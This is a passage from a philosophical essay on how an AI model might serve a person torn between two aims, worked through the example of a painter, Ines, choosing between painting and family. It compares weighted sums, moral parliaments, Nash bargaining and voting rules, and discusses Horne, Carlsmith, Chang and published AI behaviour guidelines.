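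The delegates stand for a calculation. For each column of Ines's table, the AI works out what someone who cared only about that column would accept. Suppose each column gets 50 of 100 seats. With no deal, Studio and Home are equally likely, so each side can expect 5.5, the average of 10 and 1. Halves gives each side 6, so both sides accept it. If Halves had scored 5 for both, they would have preferred an equal chance of Studio or Home.

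The parliament differs more from a weighted sum when the seats are unequal. At a weight of 0.6 on painting, a weighted sum gives Ines Studio and leaves her family part with a score of 1. With 60 seats for painting and no deal, the painting side expects 6.4 and the family side 4.6. Both would do better with a mixture of Studio and Halves that gives Studio a chance between 10% and 28%. The painting side therefore benefits from its extra seats without getting everything it wants, which seems much closer to what people mean by giving each side its due.

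The twist then undoes most of this. Halves would have at least 72 of the 100 votes, so it would win outright, and the painting side would never get the chance of Studio it had bargained for. Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would notice such a deception over time, but say we can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't. Ines, however, is a real person, and if she learned how the AI was making decisions for her, she might reasonably feel that it had cheated one of her aims.

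Newberry and Ord also claim that a parliament is better than a weighted sum at finding compromises, including some that no weighted sum would ever select. It is hard to see how their preferred voting rule could produce these. If Halves scored 5 for both sides, it would be such a compromise, but delegates who cared about average scores would reject it for the lottery, which averages 5.5. They might accept it if they were averse to risk. Ines probably is, since the average matters little to someone who will live only one of the two lives.

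### From versions to parts

None of this shows that people have parts that could be represented. Jan Kulveit's *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018) describes a mind as containing many subsystems. Each tracks some variable, such as hunger or social status, and prompts action when the variable is away from its preferred value. Kulveit, who has no formal training in cognitive neuroscience, calls this account a best guess. He thinks a utility function may describe one subsystem fairly well, but that the whole person's behaviour results from many subsystems interacting and often fits no utility function.

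If this is roughly right, an AI that serves "what Ines wants" could be doing any of four things.

| What the AI follows | In Ines's case | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| What she does or approves of, without asking her | It learns from how she spends her week | It sees which part won and misses the one that lost |
| Her answers to its questions | It asks whether to book the residency | A well-chosen question can strengthen one part |
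| The whole system, including how her parts settle disputes | It models the competition between painting and family | A more powerful model may strengthen some parts faster than others |
| What she wants the AI to do, as the AI comes to understand it | It works out for itself what helping her means | It may come to serve one part and see nothing wrong |

The most familiar danger is in asking questions. If the AI asks about the residency just after her daughter's school concert, it will probably get a different answer than it would after a friend's exhibition. Kulveit adds that not asking is hardly safer, because an AI that learns from her approval can still act to provoke a reaction from one part of her. He is also wary of listening only to the conscious, talking part of a person, since it may mostly track what other people expect. But he thinks the parts will easily agree on some things,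 such as not dying a horrible death.

One commenter was more optimistic, arguing that it would help if minds were collections of agents with their own utility functions. The commenter thought it would not be too hard to align an AI with such a collection, given a reasonable way to divide things fairly between the agents, but finding that way is most of the difficulty.

Kaj Sotala, who has written a series of essays about subagents in the mind, points out that a person's parts do not have fixed numbers of votes. Some gain influence when the person is frightened or sexually aroused. He thinks people need principles that all their parts can broadly accept, partly to stop a temporarily powerful part from doing things that the others will reverse as soon as they can. A parliament with fixed seats would protect Ines from a temporarily powerful part, but it would describe her poorly. Someone would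 have to judge how much influence each part should have, and they couldn't work that out from how much it has on a given evening.

Richard Ngo's *Coalitional agency* (2024) treats goals as subagents that bargain with each other and try to preserve themselves. Ngo is mainly interested in how AI systems' goals will develop, but he uses himself as an example, since his childhood goals still have some influence on what he does. He thinks an unsophisticated goal can keep its influence as others become more sophisticated, if it secured that influence early. Ines's wish to paint, which she formed at twelve, may be such a goal. It could deserve a place even if she has since developed better arguments for family life.

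Ngo worries that such bargains may not be binding, because a later self may be under great pressure to break a costly promise that an earlier self made in ignorance. He tentatively answers that someone who breaks her past self's promises has little reason to expect her future self to keep hers. This gives Ines some reason to honour a bargain between her aims, but not enough to hold her at sixty to one she made at thirty-five.

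Ngo (2025) argues against merging subagents into a weighted sum, because nothing in the merged agent then protects the interests of either one. He proposes that they bargain over how to make decisions, since they can't foresee every decision they will face. A simple arrangement is to give each subagent sole control of one type of decision. Ines's painting part could control studio days, and her family part could control school holidays. This may be the most practical idea in the literature for an AI that manages her calendar. It is less helpful for deciding on the residency abroad, which takes up both studio days and school holidays.

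Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) argues that nobody yet has good mathematics for agents made up of other agents. He would not be satisfied with a theory in which the parts vote and produce a contract, because a contract is not an agent. The same objection applies to any parliament for Ines. A settlement between her aims might fix how many days she paints, but she also has to be an agent who can review the settlement and change it.

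### Reflecting apart or together

A designer must also decide when the bargaining should start. Muehlhauser and Williamson mention a 2010 proposal by Nick Tarleton in which the AI first extrapolates each individual in a population completely, and the extrapolated people then negotiate. Applied to Ines's two parts, this would mean letting each reflect alone and bringing them together only at the end.

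Reflecting alone protects a weak part from a persuasive one. But fifty years of thinking only about painting would probably make the painting part more extreme, and reflecting only on care would do the same to the family part. Suppose that each comes to score Halves at 4, because a divided week now seems like a betrayal. Both would then prefer a coin toss between Studio and Home, with an expected score of 5.5, to sharing the week, so separate reflection would have removed a compromise that Ines had at the start.

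It is also unclear what a part would know if it were separated from the rest of the person. The painting part relies on knowledge of colour, money and her daughter's bedtime that belongs to Ines as a whole. An AI that extrapolates only that part has to invent a person around it, and different invented people may reach different conclusions.

If her parts reflect together, they can learn from each other. Ines might discover that she paints better when she isn't alone all day, which could raise her score for Halves. CEV's formula leans toward joint reflection for humanity, since it is based on what people would want if they "had grown up farther together". Velleman's point that anger can soften when it mixes with other feelings also supports it. The danger is that one part may eliminate the others before the bargaining begins. Kulveit suggests that a system of subagents under pressure to become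 consistent might let one of them take control and wipe out the opposition.

Reflecting together seems better, provided the AI keeps a record of where each part started. If the family part scored Studio 1 before the reflection and 9 afterward, the AI should find out why before treating the conflict as over. It should accept the change if it came from new information about what her children need, but not if it came from a long campaign of clever arguments by the other side.

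### Bargaining over Ines's week

The mathematician John Nash gave a standard rule for two-sided bargains in 1950. It starts from a fallback, which is what both sides get if they fail to agree. If painting gets *d*₁ and family gets *d*₂ in the fallback, the rule picks the option *x* with the largest product of gains,

(*s*₁(*x*) − *d*₁) × (*s*₂(*x*) − *d*₂),

among those that leave neither side worse off than the fallback. The options include lotteries, whose scores are averages.

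If Drift is the fallback, worth 3 to each side, Halves gives each side a gain of 3, for a product of 9. Studio and Home each leave one side below its fallback of 3. A lottery that gives Studio a probability *p* and Halves the rest has a product of (3 + 4*p*)(3 − 5*p*), or 9 − 3*p* − 20*p*², which falls as *p* rises from zero. Adding a chance of Home doesn't help either, by the same reasoning, so the bargain is Halves.

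Now suppose that Ines already paints most of the week and sees little of her family, so her present life scores 7 for painting and 1 for family. The painting side will not agree to Halves, because it would be worse off than it is now. The product for the same lottery is now (4*p* − 1)(5 − 5*p*), which is largest when *p* is 0.625. The bargain is therefore a 62.5% chance of Studio and a 37.5% chance of Halves. If a lottery over lives seems absurd, it can be read as five years of Studio and three of Halves. That reading makes the large assumption that the values of the years simply add up.

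| Situation | Nash bargain | Painting | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback is Drift (3, 3) | Halves | 6 | 6 |
| Fallback is a coin toss between Studio and Home (5.5, 5.5) | Halves | 6 | 6 |
| Fallback is a life of mostly painting (7, 1) | 62.5% Studio, 37.5% Halves | 8.5 | 2.9 |
| Fallback is Drift, with two painting parts | 15% Studio, 85% Halves | 6.6 | 5.25 |

The (7, 1) case is troubling. The family part gets less than half of what it gets from Drift, only because it was already doing badly. Ines may have slipped into her present life because a gallery kept calling and her children didn't complain. In a wage negotiation each side can actually walk away to its fallback, but Ines's family part can't. Choosing the fallback therefore means deciding how much past neglect should count, and "whatever she happens to be doing now" is not a neutral choice. A coin toss between the parts' favourite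 lives treats them more equally, but it has a serious flaw when one part is dangerous.

### Comparing how much each part cares

Nash's rule is attractive mainly because it needs no common scale. If the AI doubles every painting score, including the fallback, every product doubles and the same option wins. With a weighted sum, the same doubling can change the winner. If the weights are equal, the winner changes from Halves to Studio, by 10.5 to 9. Nash's rule would help in the same way with Ines's preferences at different times, which are just as hard to put on one scale.

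The drawback is that real differences in importance disappear too. Suppose painting is a pleasant hobby for Ines, and her family matters far more to her. If the two columns have the same shape, Nash's rule treats them alike. A defender can reply that the AI doesn't know how to measure this difference, so it shouldn't pretend to. But Ines may know quite well which matters more, even if she can't give a number, and a method that can't use that knowledge ignores good evidence.

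Newberry and Ord's parliament can recover some of this information through trade. Suppose Ines faces two decisions, whether to take the residency and whether to live near the studio or the school. For the painting part, winning on the residency is worth 8 and winning on the house is worth 1. For the family part, they are worth 3 and 6. If a coin flip settles each decision, each part expects 4.5. If painting gets the residency and family gets the house, they get 8 and 6. The trade needs no common scale, because each part only compares the two decisions on its own scale. Arbital's article on CEV favors parliaments for a similar reason, that a group that cares intensely about one issue can use much of its limited influence there.

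Delegates can trade only if the parliament considers several decisions together. Newberry and Ord admit that choosing how many to consider at once poses a dilemma. A parliament that takes decisions one at a time can make a series of choices that every delegate thinks is worse than another available series. Considering a whole lifetime at once avoids this, but nobody could work out what the parliament would decide. For Ines, a reasonable compromise might be to consider a year's decisions together.

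Trading also rewards exaggeration. If the painting side could pretend that Halves was worth less to it, it could demand a chance of Studio in return. Newberry and Ord mention a theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite about voters' incentives to misrepresent their preferences, and say that a stipulation about imaginary delegates can avoid the problem. An AI that could read the scores directly from an accurate model of Ines would also avoid it, but an AI that inferred them from her complaints would not, because a person can learn to complain most about the things where complaining gets results.

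### Who gets a seat

Counting the parts may be harder than comparing them. Suppose the AI decides that Ines's wish to paint is two parts, one that loves the work and one that wants recognition, and that both score her possible lives as the single part did. If the three parts have equal votes, painting now has a weight of 2/3. A weighted sum gives Studio 7 and Halves 6, so Ines moves to Studio even though only the AI's description of her has changed.

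Nash's rule is also vulnerable, but less so. With two painting parts, the product includes the painting gain twice, and the bargain from Drift shifts to a 15% chance of Studio and an 85% chance of Halves. The family part loses 0.75 points, compared with 5 under the weighted sum.

Newberry and Ord think their parliament escapes this difficulty. If someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism, it doesn't matter whether she sends 90 delegates for one theory or 9 for each of ten varieties that agree about the choice, because the total is 90 either way. This is a good reply for moral theories, where credence sets the total, but nothing obvious sets it for the parts of a person. The AI could use how strongly each part moves Ines, how long it has lasted, or how firmly she endorses it, but these measures would often give different totals. Her wish to paint might be older than her wish to care for her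 family but weaker on most days. The AI can solve the counting problem by fixing each aim's total before dividing it into parts, but it then has to make the same choice of weights that a weighted sum needed.

The painting and family parts rank Studio, Halves and Home in opposite orders, so under majority voting they cancel out in every vote between two of these lives. Any third part, however trivial, then decides all three votes.

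Adding a third part can also make the majority preferences go in a circle. Suppose the part that likes an easy life, which scores Drift at 8 and Halves at 4, scores Studio at 6 because doing one demanding thing is easier than juggling two. Then painting and family prefer Halves to Drift, family and ease prefer Drift to Studio, and painting and ease prefer Studio to Halves. An AI that took these votes one at a time could move Ines round the circle forever, with a majority supporting every move.

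Kenneth May found something like this in individual people in 1954. He asked 62 college students to choose between pairs of imaginary marriage partners. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off, the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Anyone who picks the partner who is better on two of the three qualities will choose this way, as if each quality had a vote. The experiment makes it more believable that some people decide rather like committees. However, most of the students did not choose in a circle, and answering one set of hypothetical questions is very different from living with a conflict for years.

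Changing the voting rule won't remove the difficulty entirely. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are three or more options, no rule based only on the voters' rankings can meet four reasonable conditions together. The rule should always produce a consistent ranking, and should put one option above another when every voter does. Its ranking of any two options should depend only on how the voters rank those two, and no single voter should dictate the result. The theorem doesn't apply to Nash's rule, which uses the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order, and takes all the options into account together. But the AI then has to know those gaps, and one "6" in Ines's table may be little more than a guess.

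Newberry and Ord regard circular decisions as a major theoretical defect of parliaments, but they think almost any method that resists fanaticism will have some such defect. Fanaticism here means domination by an unlikely theory that assigns enormous stakes to a choice. A part with a fixed number of seats can't gain influence by treating everything as a catastrophe, which is of some value in a person whose anxieties do this.

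### A part that wants her to suffer

Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) argues against using a parliament to combine the wishes of humanity. In its scenario, a few fanatics want everyone else, whom they regard as heretics, to suffer as much as possible. Since the delegates negotiate as if the vote were a lottery, even a tiny number of votes for maximum punishment seems to carry some risk of it. The other delegates can remove the risk only by agreeing to vote for a lesser punishment, and they will agree if the maximum is bad enough. The lesser punishment then wins by a landslide, and it can still be hideous if the AI can imagine something far worse. Deciding the actual vote by majority doesn't prevent this, because the delegates have already agreed to vote for the lesser punishment.

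In a note added to Arbital's article in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this is more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator, where each party has a chance of getting its way completely. He argued that if 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, that 1% can take over the whole future.

The same thing could happen inside one person. Suppose a small part of Ines believes that she deserves to suffer, and the AI gives it 1 seat in 100 and splits the rest equally between painting and family. Let ruin score −1,000 for both of her other parts, which is 100 times as bad as a 10 is good. Without a deal, the expected score for each of them is 0.495 × 10 + 0.495 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −4.6. Both would accept a life that scored 0 for each of them, far worse than Drift, to remove the 1% risk of ruin. If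 the self-punishing part preferred the certain misery of that life to a small chance of ruin, it would get that life.

The example depends on how bad ruin is. If the worst possible life scored 0, the self-punishing part's single seat would lower the others' expectations only from 5.5 to about 5.4. But suffering can be far worse than an ordinary good life is good, so a designer can't count on a mild worst case. A delegate might also harm her without hating her. Another of Sobel's objections is that an ideal self, used to perfection, might conclude that the ordinary person, with her limited life, would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that this objection plausibly still applies to their parliament.

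Using Drift as the fallback removes the threat, since no part has to accept less than Drift. But Nash's rule requires that no part end up worse off than the fallback, and the self-punishing part would count Halves as a loss. It would block every improvement and keep her in Drift, much as an obstructive part can under the unanimity rule. A seat would let this part either extort concessions or prevent progress, depending on the fallback, which is a good reason not to give it one.

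Cederborg's remedy is to give people influence over preferences that refer to them. The AI would count a preference about a person, say Steve, only if it expresses concern for his well-being or if he would approve of counting it. This works fairly well between people. Within Ines, every part's wishes are about the same woman's life, so the AI needs a finer distinction. Her painting part wants her to paint, which conflicts with her family part's wishes only because the week is short. Her self-punishing part would want the other parts to do badly however long the week was. An AI could give a vote to aims like painting but not to wishes that another part be frustrated.

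Guilt makes this hard to apply. A man who has badly hurt his brother may feel that he shouldn't enjoy himself until he has made amends. The part of him that feels this may be the part that best understands what he did, even if it seems to want him to suffer. If the AI excluded it, he might become happier but a worse person. The AI can test whether the wish would fade once he had apologized and repaired what he could, which would suggest that he wanted amends more than pain. If it would not fade, the AI would have to ask him whether he wants that part of himself to have a say, and his answer might depend on which part of him gave it.

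## Leaving the decision to the actual person

Some philosophers think it was always up to a guilty man to decide whether his guilt should count, so asking him is more than a fallback for when an AI's other methods fail. In their view, extrapolation can teach Ines a great deal about her possible lives and who she might become in them, but it can't choose between them for her.

The claim that some conflicts have no right answer for the AI to know until the person has chosen goes further than respect for her autonomy. A doctor can respect a patient's refusal of treatment while being sure that the patient is wrong.

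### Too many ideal selves

In *Too Many Cooks*, Horne (2022) examines the theory that a person's reasons depend on what a fully informed version of her, such as Railton's A+, would want. Horne argues that idealizing a person often produces many ideal selves who disagree with one another, although philosophers tend to assume that it produces only one.

Idealization removes desires that rest on mistakes, such as Lonnie's craving for milk, but it also adds options the person didn't know about. For example, someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit has a reason to try one if she would love it. A fully informed person knows about every life she would have loved, including ones she had never considered.

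Horne's main example is Greenie, who wants health, happiness, intellectual stimulation and good relationships, and very strongly wants to protect the environment. She might do equally well as a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or a green-tech investment banker. She might also do well as a violent eco-terrorist, with close comrades, absorbing work and an overwhelming sense of purpose. A theory based on objective values can reject that life because it harms other people. A theory based only on Greenie's informed desires has no such grounds for rejecting it if the terrorist's values are coherent.

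Perhaps a single ideal Greenie can consider all these lives at once, but finds them equally attractive and so has no advice to give. Or perhaps no single mind can do that, and there is instead an ideal conservationist, an ideal terrorist, an ideal banker and so on. The conservationist is horrified by the terrorist's zealotry, while the terrorist despises the conservationist's comfortable life. These selves needn't even keep everything Greenie values now. The banker might ruin her health and think the benefit to the environment more than made up for it.

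Horne objects to the natural way of choosing among them, which is to pick the ideal self most like the person as she is. It is unclear how to measure likeness, since one could count the values that survive, or weigh them by strength or by how long she has held them. Idealization was also supposed to correct the present self, so it is odd to give that self's opinions special weight. Finally, Horne denies that some ideal selves are more *her* than others, because each is a fully informed version of the same person.

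The last objection seems the weakest. A nearby self is easier for the actual person to understand and check, which is a practical reason to trust it more, and Yudkowsky's scheme discounts distant volitions in a similar way. But closeness would not help Ines, because the ideal self most like her has all the facts, still wants both to paint and to care for her family, and is as torn as she is.

Horne then considers letting the ideal selves vote, and mentions the Borda count, which, with four options, gives 3 points to a voter's first choice, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and 0 to the last. Suppose 60 of Ines's ideal selves are painters and 40 are carers, and each ranks her four lives by the scores in its own column. Halves wins with 200 points, against 180 for Studio, 120 for Home and 100 for Drift. This fits Horne's hunch that such votes would favour moderate options.

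Now suppose the AI leaves Drift off the ballot because every voter ranks it third. Each voter then gives the three remaining lives 2, 1 and 0 points, and Studio wins with 120, against 100 for Halves and 80 for Home. Whether Ines paints full time would depend on whether the AI listed a life that none of her ideal selves wanted.

Horne is fairly confident that some voting procedure could overcome the technical problems. The more serious objection is that the vote cuts people off from their own reasons. Nobody could work out the result unaided in time to act on it, and a person who learned the result might sensibly feel unmoved, because the selves who agreed on it may have had incompatible reasons. An AI could do the calculation for her, but the result might still leave her unmoved.

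### Choosing a trustee

Horne's own solution is that a person should do what one of her ideal selves would want her to do, the one she would choose to be if she knew about all of them. Horne compares this self to a trustee, who uses his own judgment about what is good for the people he represents, rather than a delegate, who carries out their wishes. The actual person picks the trustee, and she is completely free to pick any candidate because all of them are equally well informed and consistent.

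Choosing who to become is different from choosing what to do. Ines might like the idea of a two-year residency but dislike the future self who would be glad to have taken it. Horne thinks people already reason this way when they pick a role model, or turn down a high-powered job because they don't want to become the sort of person who succeeds in it.

One objection to giving the actual self the final say is that its ignorance and weakness of will were the reason for idealizing. Horne replies that every candidate on the list is already free of those faults. This is a good answer about the candidates, but it doesn't cover mistakes in choosing among them. Ines could still pick her trustee out of vanity or exhaustion. Horne also allows that Greenie might look over her candidates and suddenly feel that the eco-terrorist is what she was looking for all along, so an AI that helped people choose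 their trustees would need separate rules to protect everyone else.

The proposal handles changes of mind well. Suppose Ines entrusts her life to the painter at 35, then at 40 starts living as the carer would advise. On Horne's account, the carer she turned down is no longer one of her ideal selves. The AI must now idealize a woman who has painted for five years, made a commitment, and would lose something by leaving. If an ideal version of that woman would go home, going home is not a mistake. So an old extrapolation should not bind her any more than an old bargain between her parts should.

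Horne's theory, however, does not require leaving the decision to the actual person. It refers to what she *would* choose at a meeting with her ideal selves that will never take place. An AI that could simulate the meeting could act on the result without consulting her. Horne adds that the solution works only if the actual self would respond in a determinate way, and admits that otherwise the problem remains. Ines's response might well vary from one day to the next.

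### Why a better self has no final say

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a stronger reason to ask her. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he examines the view that something is valuable for a person because she would value it after some process of idealization. This had been his best guess about the nature of value, but he sees a problem with it, because there are many such processes and somebody has to say which one counts.

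The facts alone might single out a process, such as giving the person full information, but a fully informed being would be very strange. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of tiny mirrored machines computing something that the ordinary Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this being has seen something precious or has gone wrong. He also doubts that information could settle the matter. If Ines can't tell from the facts she has now which of two things to want for its own sake, it is hard to see how she could with more facts.

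Another possibility is to use whatever process the person herself endorses. But people can be as divided about how to reflect as they are about what to want. Ines might think both that she should work this out alone in a studio and that nobody should make such a decision without talking to their family. This approach also gives authority over other desires to second-order desires, like Fred's hope to hate nobody. Carlsmith asks why they should have that authority.

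Appealing to the process Ines would endorse once she was idealized doesn't help, because it is circular and too many processes would pass. A process that brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips could easily leave her grateful for it. There is also no obvious place to stop. If ten copies of her should check each step of her reasoning for a thousand years, one can always ask why it shouldn't be a hundred copies for a million years.

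Carlsmith considers the possibility that different idealization processes might converge, or might agree on enough to be useful. For example, hardly any of his plausible ideal selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. A commenter on the essay suggested idealizing in small steps, each of which approves the next, starting with changes such as removing the danger of extinction. The commenter also warned that even simple steps could change the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

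Carlsmith sees a deeper problem at the end of the process. Suppose a woman believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then gets full information. If she asks what she should do, the answer is whatever a fully informed version of her would do. But she is already that version and hasn't decided yet, so at some point she has to choose without an existing answer to consult.

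Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create themselves, throughout reflection as well as at the end. He thinks this would be true even if every process of reflection produced the same result. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his own ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend was not bound by that self and could reject both it and the process that produced it.

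He admits that he has not fully worked this out. One drawback is that if people may reject any ideal self, it becomes harder to say that anyone has the wrong values. A man set on revenge could dismiss the wiser version of himself who had given it up. Carlsmith's version of the view still allows for one kind of error, failing to get what you already value. That covers Lonnie and his glass of milk, but it may not cover the man who wants revenge. Readers who think he is making a mistake will want a less permissive theory.

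Extrapolation's remaining role is to advise. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and see what his actions really do. He would be inclined to listen if it told him to stop, but he trusts the ghost less as he imagines it becoming less like him. An AI could offer Ines such advisers, preferably ones whose reasoning she could understand. Telling her that "seventy of your hundred ideal selves chose painting" would sound like a verdict, so the AI should pass on the advisers' reasons instead of a tally.

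### Commitment and aspiration

If Ines's choice is supposed to create something, it has to differ from tossing a coin. Ruth Chang, who argues that options can be on a par, also offers an account of this difference. She holds that when the reasons people already have don't settle a choice, they can commit to one option and so give themselves a new reason for it. Committing to a friend works a little like this. Many people would have made equally good friends, but once someone has committed to this one, his troubles give her reasons that a stranger's don't.

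Chang contrasts commitment with drifting, where a person ends up with an option because it was easiest or because others expected it. Horne quotes Chang's complaint that a life of arbitrary selections "makes a travesty of the human condition".

Critics worry that if people could create reasons by an act of will, they could make anything right for themselves. Chang limits this power to cases where a person's other reasons don't settle the choice. Ines couldn't make Drift better than Halves by committing to it, since Halves serves both of her aims better.

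Suppose an AI is 95% sure that Ines would commit to Studio if she faced the choice. On Chang's view, the reason that would favour Studio comes from her commitment, and she hasn't made it yet. If the AI moved her there in advance, it would be treating its prediction as if it were her commitment. It could still reasonably look up studio rents before she decides.

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes a slower process, in which people work towards valuing something before they can see what is good about it. This happens often. A student might take a music class because she wants to love symphonies that mostly bore her now. She can't fully explain her reasons, because they depend partly on an appreciation she doesn't have yet. Callard thinks the student is still being rational, because she knows her grasp of the value is incomplete and is trying to improve it.

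Callard's aspirant differs from someone making a commitment in Chang's sense because she is trying to learn to see something and can fail. Ines may be an aspirant. From inside Drift, with a few hours a month to paint, she can't know much about what ten years of serious painting would show her. An AI might help her more by arranging three months of proper studio time than by describing it. But three months of painting would also strengthen the part of her that paints, and three months at home would strengthen the other part, so either trial would change the person who has to judge it. That is less of an objection if Ines picks the trial herself and knows that it will change her, which is roughly what an aspirant does.

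### What AI developers ask of their assistants

Today's AI assistants don't simulate anyone's ideal selves, but their developers have still had to decide how far an assistant should look beyond what a person asks for. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Carlsmith, who doubts in his essay that ideal selves have authority, is one of the document's two lead authors.

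According to the document, Claude should attend to a user's immediate desires, her deeper goals, her unstated standards, her right to make decisions about her own life, and her long-term wellbeing. In its discussion of dependence on AI, the document describes acceptable reliance as the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can simply supply it. The situation is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills.

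A user who needs the program tonight and also wants to become a programmer falls between these two cases. The test works only if she would, on reflection, endorse one of these wishes over the other. If she would still endorse both, the document's chapter on helpfulness has no separate rule for her. The nearest guidance is that Claude should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

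That guidance leans towards leaving the decision to the person, which seems right. But a person can be divided without being ambiguous. If asked what she meant, Ines could say clearly that she wants both lives. Askell and colleagues also say that a user's later instructions generally, though not always, take precedence over her earlier ones. This is sensible when someone has changed her mind, but when she is torn, it makes the decision depend on which desire she expressed last.

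OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. According to Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, it covers how to handle conflicting instructions, risky situations and sensitive topics, sets defaults for things like honesty and style, and is still being revised by OpenAI. Their short list of subjects has no separate entry for a user who is still divided after reflecting.

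A rule about conflicting instructions would cover only some of these cases. If Ines tells an assistant on Monday to keep her evenings free for painting and on Thursday to give the same evenings to her children, the assistant can detect the conflict. But if all her instructions come from the part of her that cares about family, because the children's schedule needs organizing and her painting doesn't, the assistant will see no conflict.

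Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues address conflict within a person more directly in *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025). They define socioaffective alignment as how well an AI behaves within the relationship it forms with a user, where each influences the other and the user's preferences change as a result. They describe several dilemmas this raises within one person, who has to balance how she feels now against her long-term wellbeing, protect her autonomy from an influence she may welcome, and weigh an AI's company against her ties to other people. An assistant that consoled Ines every time she missed an exhibition might improve her evening but also make Drift easier to put up with for another year.

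They propose judging such relationships by whether they support basic psychological needs, including competence, autonomy and connection with others. This could help an AI notice that a relationship is harming someone. It is less likely to help Ines decide how to live, because painting may be where she feels most competent and her family where she feels most connected, in which case the list of needs would only restate her conflict.

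### When a divided person answers

If Carlsmith and Chang are right, the AI needs Ines to make a decision that only she can make, rather than to report an answer that already exists. That would answer the obvious objection that the AI is handing the problem back to the person who couldn't solve it. She also gets the problem back with the mistakes about what her children need removed, and with a fair idea of how each life would go.

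Ines may not want the decision back. Some people find it almost unbearable to choose freely between two lives they love, and she might tell the AI to pick one and never tell her how it chose, which is also her decision to make. Carlsmith allows people to defer to any adviser they like, and an AI could agree to make choices she can later undo. It should be more reluctant to make choices she can't undo, since exhausted people hand over decisions they would otherwise have wanted to keep.

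A more troubling objection is that "the actual person" on any given evening may just be whichever part of her is in charge. One reader of Carlsmith's essay made the related point that nobody chooses among her possible advisers from a position outside herself. The AI can ask more than once, but how it combines the answers matters a lot.

Suppose the painting part of Ines answers "Studio" on 60% of days and the family part answers "Home" on the other 40%, with each day independent of the others. If the AI asks her once, it has a 60% chance of getting "Studio". If it asks on five days and follows the majority, that chance rises to 68%, and with enough days it approaches 100%. The AI would become more and more certain of a decision she had never made. If it acts only when all five answers agree, it gets "Studio" about 8% of the time and "Home" about 1%. The other 91% of the time, it correctly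 concludes that she is undecided. A woman who had settled on Studio and wavered on only 2% of days would answer "Studio" on all five days about 90% of the time.

Real moods last for weeks, so the five days should be far apart, and some should follow a good day in the studio and others a good day at home. Ines might also repeat her earlier answer to seem consistent. The test is still useful because it checks for a settled decision instead of creating one. It would be far too slow for booking a dentist appointment, so an AI should save it for choices that would be hard to reverse.

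The AI also decides which lives Ines can choose from. It describes them, orders them, and leaves out those it considers hopeless. It could steer her without lying, by describing Studio's best morning and Home's worst. Askell and colleagues forbid Claude to manipulate users against their own interests, but this protects Ines less, because both lives are in her interests.

No description is perfectly neutral, so the AI should give her ways to check the ones it offers. It could describe each life as someone who loved it would, and then as someone who left it would. It could tell her which options it had dropped and why, and let her add her own. She could also talk to people the AI didn't choose. If her answer changes when the same four lives come in a different order, that is good evidence she hasn't made up her mind. These precautions reduce the AI's influence without removing it. Kirk and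 colleagues' concern still applies, because an assistant she has used for ten years has already helped shape who she is.

### Decisions that cannot wait

Leaving the decision to Ines takes time she doesn't always have. Some deadlines are less serious than they look. If applications for the residency close on Friday, the AI can help her apply, because she can still decline a place. It can plan her calendar around the rough division of time she gave it. CEV's rule of leaving options open covers much of this.

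Occasionally every choice rules out an option. Suppose the residency's director will give the place to somebody else unless she gets an answer by midnight, and Ines is on a plane. If Ines left instructions, the AI should follow them. If she didn't, it should prefer whichever choice she could more easily undo, which may mean accepting the place and apologizing later if she doesn't want it. It should then tell her that it made the choice, so that it doesn't later treat the result as evidence of what she wanted.

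The slow deadlines are worse because nobody notices them. An AI that waited for five matching answers might wait ten years, and by then Ines's children would have left home and her skill would have faded. She would have ended up with Drift without anyone choosing it. Respecting an undecided person therefore has to include telling her what she is likely to lose, for each of her aims, if she stays undecided for another year.

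The AI can also ask Ines what should happen if she hasn't decided by September, which is an easier question. She might name Halves, or her sister, or a coin. People who can't choose between two lives can often agree to a way of choosing, and the authority stays with her. But as Carlsmith pointed out, a person can be torn about procedures too. If Ines is torn about them, the AI has to fall back on a rule that its designers picked, such as a weighted sum or a bargain between her parts. It should tell her which rule it used, what the other rules would have given her, and how long she has to change the result.

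## How a procedure of reflection can favour one part

A weighted sum, a vote and a bargain all start from what Ines cares about after she has reflected. Somebody has to decide how she reflects, and that choice can settle her conflict before the AI applies any of these rules. Reflection is path dependent when its end point varies with its order, length or method. Path dependence may hardly matter for a person whose wishes agree, but Ines has two aims of similar strength, so a slight bias in the procedure may decide which one prevails.

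Whoever designs the procedure has to make choices that don't appear to favour any part of the person: the order in which she meets arguments and experiences, the medium that conveys them, when she stops, and which part of her gains self-control.

### The last word

Let *w* be the weight on painting in Ines's weighted sum, starting at 0.5. The AI puts the case for each aim to her in turn. The case for painting always moves *w* a third of the way to 1, and the case for family always moves it a third of the way to 0:

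- painting: *w* becomes *w* + (1 − *w*)/3
- family: *w* becomes *w* − *w*/3

The table shows what happens if she hears the case for painting first in every round.

| Case she has just heard | *w* | Life with the highest total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | Halves |
| Painting, round 1 | 0.667 | Studio |
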